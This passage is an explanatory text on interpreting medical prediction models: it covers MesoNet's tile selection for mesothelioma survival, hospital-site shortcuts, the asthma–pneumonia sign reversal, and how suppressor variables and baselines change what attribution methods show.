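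In 2019, Pierre Courtiol and colleagues described MesoNet in *Nature Medicine*. The model predicts patients' survival from scans of mesothelioma slides. Many of the regions that contributed most to its predictions were in the stroma, the supporting tissue around the tumour cells. Owkin, the company that built the model, announced the result under the title *AI can identify regions of tumour unexpectedly predictive of patient survival*.

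### How the model selects tiles

A scanned slide can be 100,000 pixels wide, and the only label is how long the patient lived. MesoNet builds on CHOWDER, a method that Courtiol, Tramel and colleagues (2018), in *Classification and Disease Localization in Histopathology Using Only Global Labels*, designed for such data. Software cuts the slide into square tiles, each 112 micrometres wide, which leaves room for dozens of cells. ResNet-50, a network trained on everyday photographs, turns each tile $t$ into a list $k_t$ of 2,048 numbers. The model then gives the tile a single score,

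$$e_t = w \cdot k_t,$$

where the weights $w$ are learned from the survival data and are the same for every tile. It sorts the $M$ scores from lowest to highest, keeps only the $R$ lowest and the $R$ highest, and passes them to a small network $g$:

$$\text{prediction} = g\big(e_{(1)}, \dots, e_{(R)},\; e_{(M-R+1)}, \dots, e_{(M)}\big)$$

In CHOWDER, $R = 5$ worked best, so ten numbers determined the output for a slide with thousands of tiles.

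A CHOWDER model selects tiles as part of its computation, so the list of selected tiles is an exact record of what reached the final network. A Grad-CAM map, by contrast, is an estimate made afterwards.

Suppose $R = 2$ and eight tiles score −3.1, −2.4, −0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 2.8 and 3.6. The final network receives −3.1, −2.4, 2.8 and 3.6. Raising the 1.1 to 2.0 does not change this input, but deleting the tile that scored 3.6 brings in the 1.1. On a real slide, the replacement would probably score almost as high as the deleted tile, so the prediction might barely move even though the model had relied on that tile. Removing one tile at a time would therefore underestimate its importance, and it would be better to remove all the tiles of one tissue type.

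$g$ can use the scores in either direction, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. *Improving Interpretability for Computer-aided Diagnosis tools on Whole Slide Imaging* (2020) computed gradient-based attributions for the ten scores in a CHOWDER model that detected tumours. Across 129 test slides, the lowest scores separated the two classes, and lower values made a "tumour" prediction more likely.

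### What inside a tile matters

Each tile's score is known exactly, but not what in the tile produced it. The score is a sum of 2,048 terms, $w_p k_{t,p}$, so each feature's contribution is easy to calculate, but the features aren't labelled with what they represent. A tile of stroma may contain immune cells and collagen fibres, and it also has a particular shade of pink and a particular sharpness. Any of these could have raised its score.

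*Improving Interpretability* tried to identify the features by collecting the seven tiles that activated each one most strongly. Pathologists found these sets highly interpretable and related to the right class. That makes the features plausible, but the tiles in a set may share a stain colour as well as a cell type. Changing the colour digitally without altering the cells, and measuring the change in $e_t$, would help to separate the effect of colour from that of cell type.

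### How well MesoNet predicted survival

The slides came from MESOBANK, a French national database. Pharmaphorum's *Owkin's machine learning tech to inform mesothelioma trials* reports that the database has nearly 3,000 patients and several contributing institutions. *The Application of Deep Learning in Cancer Prognosis Prediction* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports that the developers used 2,300 slides for training and 681 for testing. They also tested the model on 56 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with slides from many centres.

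The usual measure for such predictions is the concordance index (C-index). For pairs of patients whose order of death is known, it is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first. Guessing gives 0.5. MesoNet had a C-index of 0.656 on the TCGA patients, so it ranked about two-thirds of the pairs correctly. It predicted survival better than the pathologists' three types did. Its accuracy is useful but modest, and 56 patients are too few to estimate it precisely.

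MesoNet did not beat a much simpler model called MeanPool, which averages the features of all the tiles and applies linear weights $v$:

$$v \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_t k_t\Big) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_t v \cdot k_t$$

Averaging uses every tile. Courtiol and colleagues had noticed in their earlier work that it does well when disease is spread through the slide and badly when disease occupies a small area. The information about survival in mesothelioma is therefore probably widespread. The selected tiles show where MesoNet found it, but other tiles may be just as informative.

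### Does the tissue make biological sense?

Owkin worked with expert mesothelioma pathologists to interpret the results. They listed stroma, the location of tumour cells, inflammation, cellular diversity and blood vessels as informative features. These are at least properties of tissue, unlike a side marker on a radiograph. But the list covers much of what a slide can show, and an expert who knows that a tile is supposed to be important may find a reason why it is. Owkin also had a commercial interest, as five of its staff had a patent pending on mesothelioma feature detection.

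A review by pathologists is more convincing when they don't know the outcome. Seyedshahi, Rakovic and colleagues (2025), in *A histomorphological atlas of resected mesothelioma discovered by self-supervised learning*, arranged one for a different model. They trained a network without labels on 3,446 slides from Leicester in England, then grouped about 3.2 million tiles into 47 recurring patterns. Specialists from three centres described each pattern without access to the full slides or labels. Their agreement was only fair to moderate, though better for inflammation than for the arrangement of spindle cells. The researchers then used the share of each pattern in a patient's slides to predict survival. Four patterns stood out:

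| Pattern | Log hazard ratio (95% interval) | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Epithelioid nests in bland stroma | −0.089 (−0.145 to −0.034) | Longer |
| Dense lymphocytes (immune cells) | −0.062 (−0.109 to −0.016) | Longer |
| Transitional mesothelioma | 0.042 (0.008 to 0.077) | Shorter |
| Disorderly spindle cells | 0.052 (0.006 to 0.098) | Shorter |

With 47 patterns, chance alone would produce two or three results below the usual 5% threshold, so the table's results need supporting evidence from elsewhere. Such evidence exists for the last two rows. Spindle cells define the type of mesothelioma with the worst prognosis, and transitional mesothelioma is a known intermediate form. In *Comprehensive Molecular and Pathologic Evaluation of Transitional Mesothelioma*, Galateau Salle, Le Stang and colleagues (2020) found a median survival of 6.7 months for the transitional form. Sixteen pathologists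 agreed only moderately on which tumours had the transitional pattern. CHOWDER identified it with 94% accuracy, although from only 67 cases.

There was also some earlier evidence for inflammation. *MDM2 and HIF1alpha expression levels in different histologic subtypes* (2015) compared 32 epithelioid tumours with 28 of the more lethal types and found more inflammation in the epithelioid group, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.044). After MesoNet, two pathologists graded immune cells in the stroma for a 2022 study, without knowing the patients' baseline characteristics. The study's title describes *Lymphocyte predominance in blood, pleural fluid, and tumour stroma* as a prognostic marker. But in *An integrative histopathologic clustering model based on immuno‐matrix elements*, Balancin, Teodoro and colleagues (2020) write that earlier studies of the tissue around the tumour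 often failed to adjust adequately for confounders.

The evidence for the stroma itself is weaker. Ollila, Paajanen and colleagues (2021), in *High tumor cell platelet‐derived growth factor receptor beta expression*, note that nobody had systematically studied whether stromal fibroblasts, the cells that make collagen, affect survival in mesothelioma. They measured seven fibroblast proteins in 74 patients, separately in the stroma and the tumour cells. High levels of two proteins in the stroma were associated with shorter survival, but neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The only result that did was for a protein in the tumour cells, and the researchers confirmed it in another 117 patients.

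Some of the surprise may also come from calling this tissue "stroma", because some of it could be tumour. Sarcomatoid tumour cells can look like fibroblasts, and in the Leicester atlas several patterns typical of sarcomatoid disease had strong fibroblast gene activity. Among patients with sarcomatoid or biphasic tumours, a pattern of bland spindle cells and collagen predicted shorter survival. Seyedshahi and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be a form of the cancer that looks harmless under the microscope. If MesoNet's tiles included such areas, the model was partly detecting tumour that a pathologist would take for supporting tissue.

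Gene activity provides a check that doesn't depend on slide colour. In TCGA patients, the dense-lymphocyte pattern correlated with the activity of genes typical of immune cells, and the spindle-cell patterns correlated with a marker of cell division. This supports the pathologists' descriptions, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because genetic measurements in TCGA also vary with the hospital that supplied the tissue.

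### Could the hospital explain the result?

Laboratories use different stain recipes, staining times and scanners. Their patients also differ in age, stage of disease and treatment. A model could therefore learn to predict shorter survival from a certain shade of pink because slides with that shade come from a hospital whose patients die sooner.

Networks can recognise which hospital a slide came from. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer, not including mesothelioma. A network trained to identify the contributing hospital achieved AUCs from 0.964 to 0.998. The average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer after stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of slides to make them more alike. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) identified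 the hospital with 70% accuracy among more than 140 institutions, using features from a network trained only on non-medical objects, as MesoNet's ResNet-50 was.

To see whether this affects predictions, Howard and colleagues compared the usual test, in which patients from the same hospital can appear in both the training and test data, with a stricter one that keeps each hospital's patients together in one set. Under the stricter test, the AUC for predicting whether squamous lung cancer would progress within three years fell from 0.589 to 0.485, which is no better than guessing, and the AUC for head and neck cancer fell from 0.614 to 0.548. Predictions of tumour type and grade, which have a clear basis in the tissue, barely changed. Survival models are therefore more exposed to this problem than most.

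A little arithmetic shows how a hospital shortcut could hide in a C-index. Let $q$ be the share of patient pairs from the same hospital:

$$C = q\,C_{\text{same}} + (1-q)\,C_{\text{different}}$$

With ten hospitals of equal size, $q$ is about 0.1. A model that detected only the hospital would have $C_{\text{same}} = 0.5$, but it could still reach 0.65 overall by correctly ranking 67% of the pairs from different hospitals. Reporting $C_{\text{same}}$ separately would reveal this.

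The results on the 681 French test slides don't rule out such a shortcut if those slides came from the same hospitals as the training slides. The TCGA result is better evidence, since colours typical of particular French laboratories should help the model little there. Howard and colleagues list mesothelioma among the cancers for which a prognostic model performed well on external data. As with the COVID-19 detectors, though, a shortcut could still work on external data. For example, patients fit enough for major surgery may live longer, and surgical specimens look different from small biopsies, so a model could predict survival partly by recognising the type of specimen.

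One hospital stained all the slides in the Leicester atlas, and every patient had surgery, so neither the hospital of origin nor the choice between surgery and biopsy can explain the model's C-index of 0.65 on held-out patients. Staining could still have drifted over the years as treatment changed, which would link stain to survival. But the model also scored 0.65 on the TCGA patients without further training, close to MesoNet's 0.656, and a drift in Leicester's stains would be unlikely to predict survival there too.

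This is good evidence that mesothelioma tissue contains information about survival beyond the hospital's signature, and that inflammation and the tissue around the tumour carry some of that information. It justifies treating MesoNet's stromal tiles as a biological lead, but it doesn't show that MesoNet scored those tiles highly for the same reasons, because the Leicester model is a separate model with its own features.

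### A test on French biopsies

Most mesothelioma patients have only a small biopsy. *Cross-Domain Validation of a Resection-Trained Self-Supervised Model on Multicentre Mesothelioma Biopsies* (Seyedshahi, Damiola and colleagues, 2025) applied the Leicester network to biopsies from 976 French patients. The French laboratories add saffron to the stain, which turns collagen orange, so this was a severe test of the network on new colours. It distinguished epithelioid from other tumours with an AUC of 0.92, but its C-index for survival was only 0.60. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the small amount of surrounding tissue in a biopsy.

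Only the network that describes the tiles came unchanged from Leicester. The researchers regrouped the French tiles and fitted a new survival model to them, so the 0.60 doesn't show that the Leicester patterns predict survival in France. They kept each patient's slides together when splitting the data, but they don't report doing the same for hospitals, and they acknowledge that they could not fully rule out subtle site effects. The p-value they report for the difference in survival between high-risk and low-risk patients, about $4 \times 10^{-29}$, was calculated partly on patients used to fit the model, so the 0.60 is a better guide to the model's performance.

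The pattern most strongly linked to longer survival was inflamed fat. It may reflect an active immune response, as the researchers suggest, or it may depend on where the doctor took the biopsy. The slides came through the Lyon centre that houses MESOBANK, so some may be from patients whose slides trained MesoNet.

MesoNet ranks patients by expected survival, but a patient with a poor prognosis may or may not benefit from a different treatment. The 2026 review *Multiomics Research Strategies in Cancer* therefore goes beyond the evidence when it includes MesoNet among classifiers that can give doctors more accurate and appropriate treatment strategies.

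## Risk factors with the wrong sign: asthma, pneumonia and suppressor variables

The best-known sign reversal in medical machine learning comes from using predictions of survival for a separate task, deciding whom to treat. In the mid-1990s, a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of its programs produced rules that people could read. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), the program learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than the general population, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor.

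Because of the rule, the project chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, over a neural network, even though the network had a higher AUC on one dataset (0.86 against 0.77). The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they had no way to find similar patterns that no rule had revealed. For example, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The logistic regression's asthma weight was also negative, but it was easy to change.

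### An additive model leaves no explanation method to blame

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a generalized additive model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is a curve learned for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is a function learned for a pair of features. The final model used 46 features and 10 of their 1,035 possible pairs.

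An additive model computes its output by summing the contributions themselves, so a negative asthma term can't be an error of the attribution method. The choice of baseline doesn't explain it either, because centring each curve to average zero over the training patients doesn't change the difference between the scores for having asthma and not having it.

The terms are in log odds. For example, a term of −0.3 would lower a 10% risk to 7.6%, because it would reduce the log odds from −2.197 to −2.497.

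The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. On the 4,352 patients held back for testing, the additive model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the more readable model was no less accurate. Its terms for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were all negative, and the 1990s study had not flagged the last two. Asthma had the same sign in the rules, the logistic regression and the additive model, so the pattern almost certainly comes from the data and not from a quirk of one model.

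### The right sign for prediction, the wrong one for admission

The accepted reason is that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model trained on such records estimates

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_t P(\text{death} \mid x, t)\,P(t \mid x),$$

where $t$ is the treatment that patients with features $x$ received. Invented figures for otherwise similar patients show how the sign can reverse:

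| | Risk in intensive care | Risk in ordinary care | Share in intensive care | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 6% | 24% | 90% | 7.8% |
| No asthma | 4% | 14% | 20% | 12.0% |

Asthma raises the risk under either kind of care, yet patients with asthma have a lower overall risk. The prediction of 7.8% is correct as long as hospitals keep treating these patients as they do now. If a hospital gives a patient ordinary care because of this prediction, that patient's risk rises to 24%.

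In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) points out that the same model would suit an insurer, which wants to know how many customers will die under existing care. Leaving out the asthma effect would make the insurer's estimates worse.

According to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), the models were meant to help doctors choose between hospital and home care, but the project's data came from hospital patients. The records therefore could not show how patients, with or without asthma, would have fared at home.

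*The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, a 1995 paper from the project, states that a model should very rarely recommend outpatient care for someone who should be in hospital. But the 1997 evaluation measured errors in predicted survival. If a model predicted that an asthma patient would survive, and the patient survived because of intensive care, the prediction counted as correct. The evaluation therefore could not reveal the danger of sending such patients home.

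### How strong is the evidence for the accepted reason?

The 2015 paper states as fact that asthma patients received intensive care. Caruana's 2017 account is more cautious, reporting that the project's doctors thought these patients were "probably" admitted at once and probably also noticed breathing trouble and sought help sooner. Neither account compares asthma patients who received intensive care with similar patients who did not.

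*Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (Zein and Erzurum, 2017) compared 23,386 Americans with asthma and 203,603 without, all in hospital with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. After adjustment for age, income, other illnesses and other factors, the odds of dying in hospital were 59% lower with asthma. The odds of entering intensive care were also about 20% lower, although we would expect them to be higher if the accepted reason were correct. Zein and Erzurum suggest instead that the overactive immune response in asthma clears infections faster.

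*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 people with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All the patients were in intensive care, so being sent there can't explain the gap, although arriving earlier might. The stable-asthma group had only 125 patients.

These studies don't refute the doctors, since they cover different years and partly different illnesses. Hospitals may also admit people with asthma when their infections are still mild, so those patients would be less likely to need intensive care or die.

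The negative sign is harmless if asthma itself protects against infection, since asthma would then also lower the risk at home, but it is dangerous if the cause is prompt treatment. The asthma term would be negative either way, so inspecting the model cannot show which explanation is right. An experiment that withheld care from some patients might, but Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising care to collect better data is usually unethical.

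### Repairing the asthma term

In an additive model, an expert can flatten the asthma term to zero or redraw it as positive. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for such edits, flattens it, so that a patient with asthma gets an average risk. This is safer than a negative term, but if Caruana and colleagues are right that asthma patients have a much higher risk when not in hospital, zero is still too low, and the hospital records don't contain the correct positive value.

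Caruana warns that removing variables like asthma does not solve the problem. The data also includes wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a model retrained without the asthma column could recover part of the asthma pattern from them. Editing the asthma term after training leaves the other terms unchanged.

### A useful input that is unrelated to the target

In the pneumonia data, asthma did go with a lower death rate. A feature can also get a negative weight when it has no association with the target at all. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a minimal example, with a signal $s$ to predict and an unrelated disturbance $d$:

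$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad s = x_1 - x_2$$

The model needs a weight of −1 on $x_2$, although $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $s$.

A weighbridge works this way. Let $s$ be a truck's load in tonnes, $x_1$ the total weight on the scale and $x_2$ the weight of the empty truck. Suppose that four combinations are equally common:

| Load $s$ | Empty truck $x_2$ | Total $x_1$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
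|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

Light and heavy trucks both carry 4 tonnes on average, so the empty weight alone doesn't help predict the load. But two of the combinations weigh 14 tonnes in total, and only the empty weight shows whether the load is 2 or 6 tonnes. For a given total, a heavier truck means a smaller load, so the empty weight has a coefficient of −1. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to cancel noise in another input.

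*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may have to correct each reading for the patient's age, which makes age a suppressor variable.

A suppressor can also produce a sign reversal in the strict sense. Suppose heavy trucks usually carry heavy loads, so the first and last rows of the table each cover 40% of trucks and the middle rows 10% each. Heavy trucks now carry 5.2 tonnes on average and light ones 2.8, so an expert would expect a positive weight for $x_2$. The correct weight is still −1, because the load still equals the total mass minus the truck's mass.

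The negative term for chronic lung disease may have a similar origin. Some people with chronic lung disease have high carbon dioxide in their blood even when they are well, so a high reading is less alarming in them. The pneumonia model includes carbon dioxide, and a negative term for lung disease could partly correct for this difference. Caruana and colleagues instead suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommend further investigation before anyone edits the term.

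### Removing the suppressor, or moving the model

With the original four equally common trucks, the model makes no errors. Someone who always guessed the average load of 4 tonnes would have a mean squared error of 4. Without $x_2$, the best linear rule is

$$\hat{s} = 4 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(d)}\,(x_1 - 14) = 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - 14),$$

with a mean squared error of 2. Dropping an input that is unrelated to the load therefore loses half of what the model could predict.

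Masking gives a different result. If an investigator keeps the trained model but replaces $x_2$ with its average of 10, every prediction is off by 2 tonnes and the error is 4, no better than guessing. The masked model subtracts 10 tonnes whatever the truck weighs, whereas a retrained model learns to rely less on the scale reading.

Now suppose that a new depot takes the empty weights from old files. The recorded $x_2$ has the same average and spread as before, but its correlation with the true truck weight $d$ is only $\rho$. The model's error becomes

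$$\mathrm{Var}(d - x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)(1-\rho) = 8(1-\rho).$$

At $\rho = 0.75$, the error is 2, the same as for a model that never had the empty weights. At $\rho = 0.5$, the error is the same as from guessing the average load, and at $\rho = 0$ it is twice that.

The COVID-19 detectors failed at new hospitals when the association between a shortcut and the disease changed. Here the association between $x_2$ and the load is zero at both depots, so monitoring it would give no warning. Monitoring the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ would reveal the change, because that correlation falls from 0.71 at the first depot to 0 when the files are useless.

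### Which attribution methods score the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do with a noisier version of this problem. Both features contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $x_1$ contains the signal. The best possible classifier has the weights

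$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where $\alpha$ only sets the overall scale. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it can be more than twice the size of $w_1$.

The same methods can be applied to the weighbridge. For a truck that weighs 14 tonnes in total and 8 tonnes empty, and carries 6, they give these scores:

| Method | Total weight $x_1$ | Empty truck $x_2$ |
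|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from the average truck | 0 | 2 |
| SHAP, features treated as independent | 0 | 2 |
| SHAP, correlations included | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 16 | 8 |
| Pattern | 4 | 0 |
| FIRM | 1.41 | 0 |

Permutation importance is the rise in squared error when one feature's values are shuffled among the trucks. Pattern is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. FIRM measures how much the average output varies between trucks with different values of the feature. These last three describe the model over all trucks. Units differ between methods, so values can be compared only within a row.

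The SHAP result that treats the features as independent is the most striking. This truck carries 2 tonnes more than average, and the method gives all the credit to the empty weight, because the total of 14 is exactly average. (With a baseline of zero, the empty weight would get −8 instead.)

LIME also gives the suppressor a non-zero score, because it approximates the model's weights. So do counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the input that would alter the result. To lower the predicted load by 2 tonnes, the smallest change subtracts 1 tonne from the total weight and adds 1 tonne to the truck's weight. Wilming and colleagues reach the same conclusion for integrated gradients, but their formula contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear model. The correct score, $w_2(x_2 - x_2')$, is also non-zero unless $x_2$ equals its baseline $x_2'$.

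Wilming and colleagues say that Pattern and FIRM succeed because they use correlations in the training data. Using the correlations isn't enough, however, since the version of SHAP that includes them still gives the suppressor half the credit.

### Image benchmarks and a newer method

In photographs, background that shows the general lighting can be a suppressor, because a model can use it to correct the brightness of an object. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built artificial images to test this in *XAI-TRIS*. Each image contained T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a background of random noise, smoothed noise or ordinary photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside a shape helps reveal the noise under the shape.

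The models seem to have used this. In the simplest task, a linear classifier was 89.7% accurate on random noise and 100% on smoothed noise, although the shapes were fainter against the smoothed noise. Clark and colleagues measured how well sixteen attribution methods highlighted the shapes rather than the background. In most cases, the methods did worse on smoothed noise. When the shapes could appear anywhere in the picture, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods on smoothed noise.

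An edge filter can do well on this benchmark without access to the model, so a high score doesn't show that a map explains the model. The benchmark measures whether a method finds the pixels that carry information about the class, so a faithful map of a model that subtracts the background would score poorly.

PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, tries to respect both the model and the data. It starts from the linear weights $w$ that LIME or a similar method gives for one input. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, computes $\tilde{y} = w \cdot x$ for each, and scores every feature by how closely it varies with that result:

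$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable. The method uses $\tilde{y}$ instead of the true label because, according to Gjølbye and colleagues, using the true label would explain the task rather than the model.

In their example, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The ideal model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, and its gradients for the three features are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, these are −1, 2 and 3, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets the largest score. With these gradients as the weights $w_i$, the covariance of $x_3$ with $\tilde{y}$ is proportional to $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = -1 - 2 + 3 = 0$, so PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of zero.

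This calculation uses the covariances of the whole population. In a very small neighbourhood, the features of the weighted examples are almost uncorrelated, so the scores go back to the original weights. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to preserve the correlations but narrow enough for the linear fit to be accurate.

On the block images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks, but for moving shapes on smoothed noise it did no better than edge filters and sometimes did worse. Its attributions also aligned well with artificial lesions in brain scans, where the edge filters failed. But the researchers tuned every method against the known correct answer, which nobody has for a real model. PatternLocal also needs representative training data and images in which the same parts appear in roughly the same place.

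### False positive or faithful score?

Haufe and colleagues argue that a score for a suppressor is a false positive. Their criterion, the statistical association property, requires that

$$\text{a non-zero score for } x_j \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y,$$

meaning that any feature with a score must be statistically associated with the target $y$. They maintain that people already read attributions in this way. A doctor who sees a high score for an irrelevant feature may reject a good model, and a scientist may go looking for a mechanism that doesn't exist.

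The obvious reply is that the model does use the variable. It computes $x_1 - x_2$, so if a clerk types in an empty weight that is 1 tonne too high, the predicted load falls by 1 tonne. The score of −1 is therefore faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. A score of zero would hide the fact that out-of-date empty weights can ruin the predictions. Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to find the features "actually used by a model", but they consider this insufficient for judging models, making discoveries or choosing interventions. They also object to the usual tests of faithfulness, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse and so its score will pass an intervention test.

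The disagreement is easier to see with two different interventions. Changing the typed weight and nothing else changes the output. Moving the same load to a heavier truck raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, and the output stays the same:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = -1, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{d}{dd}\big[(s + d) - d\big] = 0$$

The model depends on the entry in the form, not on the truck itself. An engineer who wants to know which faulty inputs would cause errors needs the first result, because it explains the model. Someone who wants to know what is associated with heavy loads is asking about the world, and the answer doesn't depend on the model.

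Haufe and colleagues give an example from hiring in which a test underrates one group of applicants by 10 points, although the groups are equally able. A fair model has to use group membership to add the 10 points back. A regulator might take the attribution score for group membership as proof of discrimination and have the input removed, which would leave the predictions biased against the underrated group.

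Taken literally, the association criterion can rule out relevant features. In Gjølbye and colleagues' example with $s_1 s_2$, knowing only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ leaves both labels equally likely, so their scores would count as false positives too, although the label depends on the signals they carry. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are linked to the target by construction, but that requires knowing how the data was made. Wilming and colleagues also concede that the correct score is unclear when a suppressor carries a little of the signal, as it does when heavy trucks tend to carry heavy loads.

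Asthma passes the association test because it was associated with fewer deaths in the data. An attribution can therefore be faithful to the model and correct about the data but still be a dangerous guide to treatment. The asthma rule illustrates why Haufe and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary but not sufficient.

### Checks that separate the two kinds of reversal

A natural first check is the feature's own association with the target. For asthma, this means comparing the death rates of patients with and without it, which doesn't require a model. If the raw difference has the same sign as the score, as the 1990s rule implies for asthma, a suppressor isn't needed to explain the score. If there is no raw difference, or it has the opposite sign, the model is probably using the feature to correct another one.

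The next test is to compare cases that match on the other features. Among trucks with a total weight of 14 tonnes, those that are heavier when empty carry less. Another test is to retrain the model without the feature suspected of causing the unexpected sign. Without $x_1$, the best weight for $x_2$ changes from −1 to 0, or to +0.6 if heavy trucks tend to carry heavy loads. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves in their model would also change if they added or removed correlated features. With 46 features, however, few patients match on all the others, and removing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination.

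Neither comparison shows why an association exists. The pneumonia model assigns a low risk to patients with a recorded respiration rate of 0, which in this dataset means that the value is missing. These patients' risk really is low, both before and after adjusting for other features, but explaining it requires knowing how the hospital filled in its records.

The same kind of knowledge determines what to do about a reversed sign. If patients with asthma survive because they get prompt treatment, the asthma term has to change before anyone uses the model to decide on admissions. The coefficient of −1 on the empty truck's weight should stay, but someone should regularly check that the recorded weights still match the trucks.

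## Masked inputs and baselines: one model, opposite signs

A feature with a negative weight can still get a positive score, as the sky did in the toy dog classifier when the baseline was the average photograph. Suppose that a lender's linear model takes one point off an applicant's credit score for every missed payment, and that an applicant has missed three. The attribution for missed payments is the weight times the distance from the baseline, $a = w\,(x - x')$. Baselines of 0 and 4 give

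$$-1 \times (3 - 0) = -3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1 \times (3 - 4) = +1.$$

With a baseline of 0, the score compares the applicant with someone who has never missed a payment. A baseline of 4 might be the average at a lender that specialises in people with poor credit, and this applicant is one point better than that average. A reader who sees only the +1 could conclude that the model rewards missed payments.

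### Zero, average and black baselines

Many programs use zero as the default baseline, although zero often has no particular meaning. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. For one man, gender gets a score of 0 if the data codes men as 0, because the zero baseline is then also a man. If the data codes men as 1, the baseline is a woman and gender gets a score of −10, even though both versions of the model make the same predictions.

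An average baseline gives the same score under either coding (−5, if half the people are men), but it compares the man with someone who is half male and half female. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about physical systems, whose average state may never occur. It still counts an explicit baseline as an advantage, because the baseline makes the question clear.

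With the usual black baseline for images, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$, however much the model relies on that pixel being black. For example, a toy model of contrast might compute $f = x_1 - x_2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A white pixel ($x_1 = 1$) beside a black one ($x_2 = 0$) then gives an output of 1, and integrated gradients credits all of it to the white pixel.

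| Baseline | Score of the white pixel | Score of the black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 1 | 0 |
| All white | 0 | 1 |
| All mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero. Here it is zero for all three baselines, so the check doesn't help choose between them. Grey isn't neutral either, because pixels of that grey would get no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses several other baselines for image classifiers and the assumptions behind each.

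Sometimes the purpose of an explanation justifies the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that for a refused loan, the baseline should match the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and only features the applicant could change can receive any.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines an ideal baseline for medical data along similar lines. The model's prediction for this baseline is neutral, and the baseline differs from the patient's data only in the features that cause the diagnosis, so those features receive all the attribution. But such a baseline is poorly suited to finding shortcuts. If it keeps the side marker from the original radiograph, the marker gets a score of zero even when the model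 relies on it. The loan baseline would hide a reliance on age in the same way.

### Inputs that exist only for the explanation

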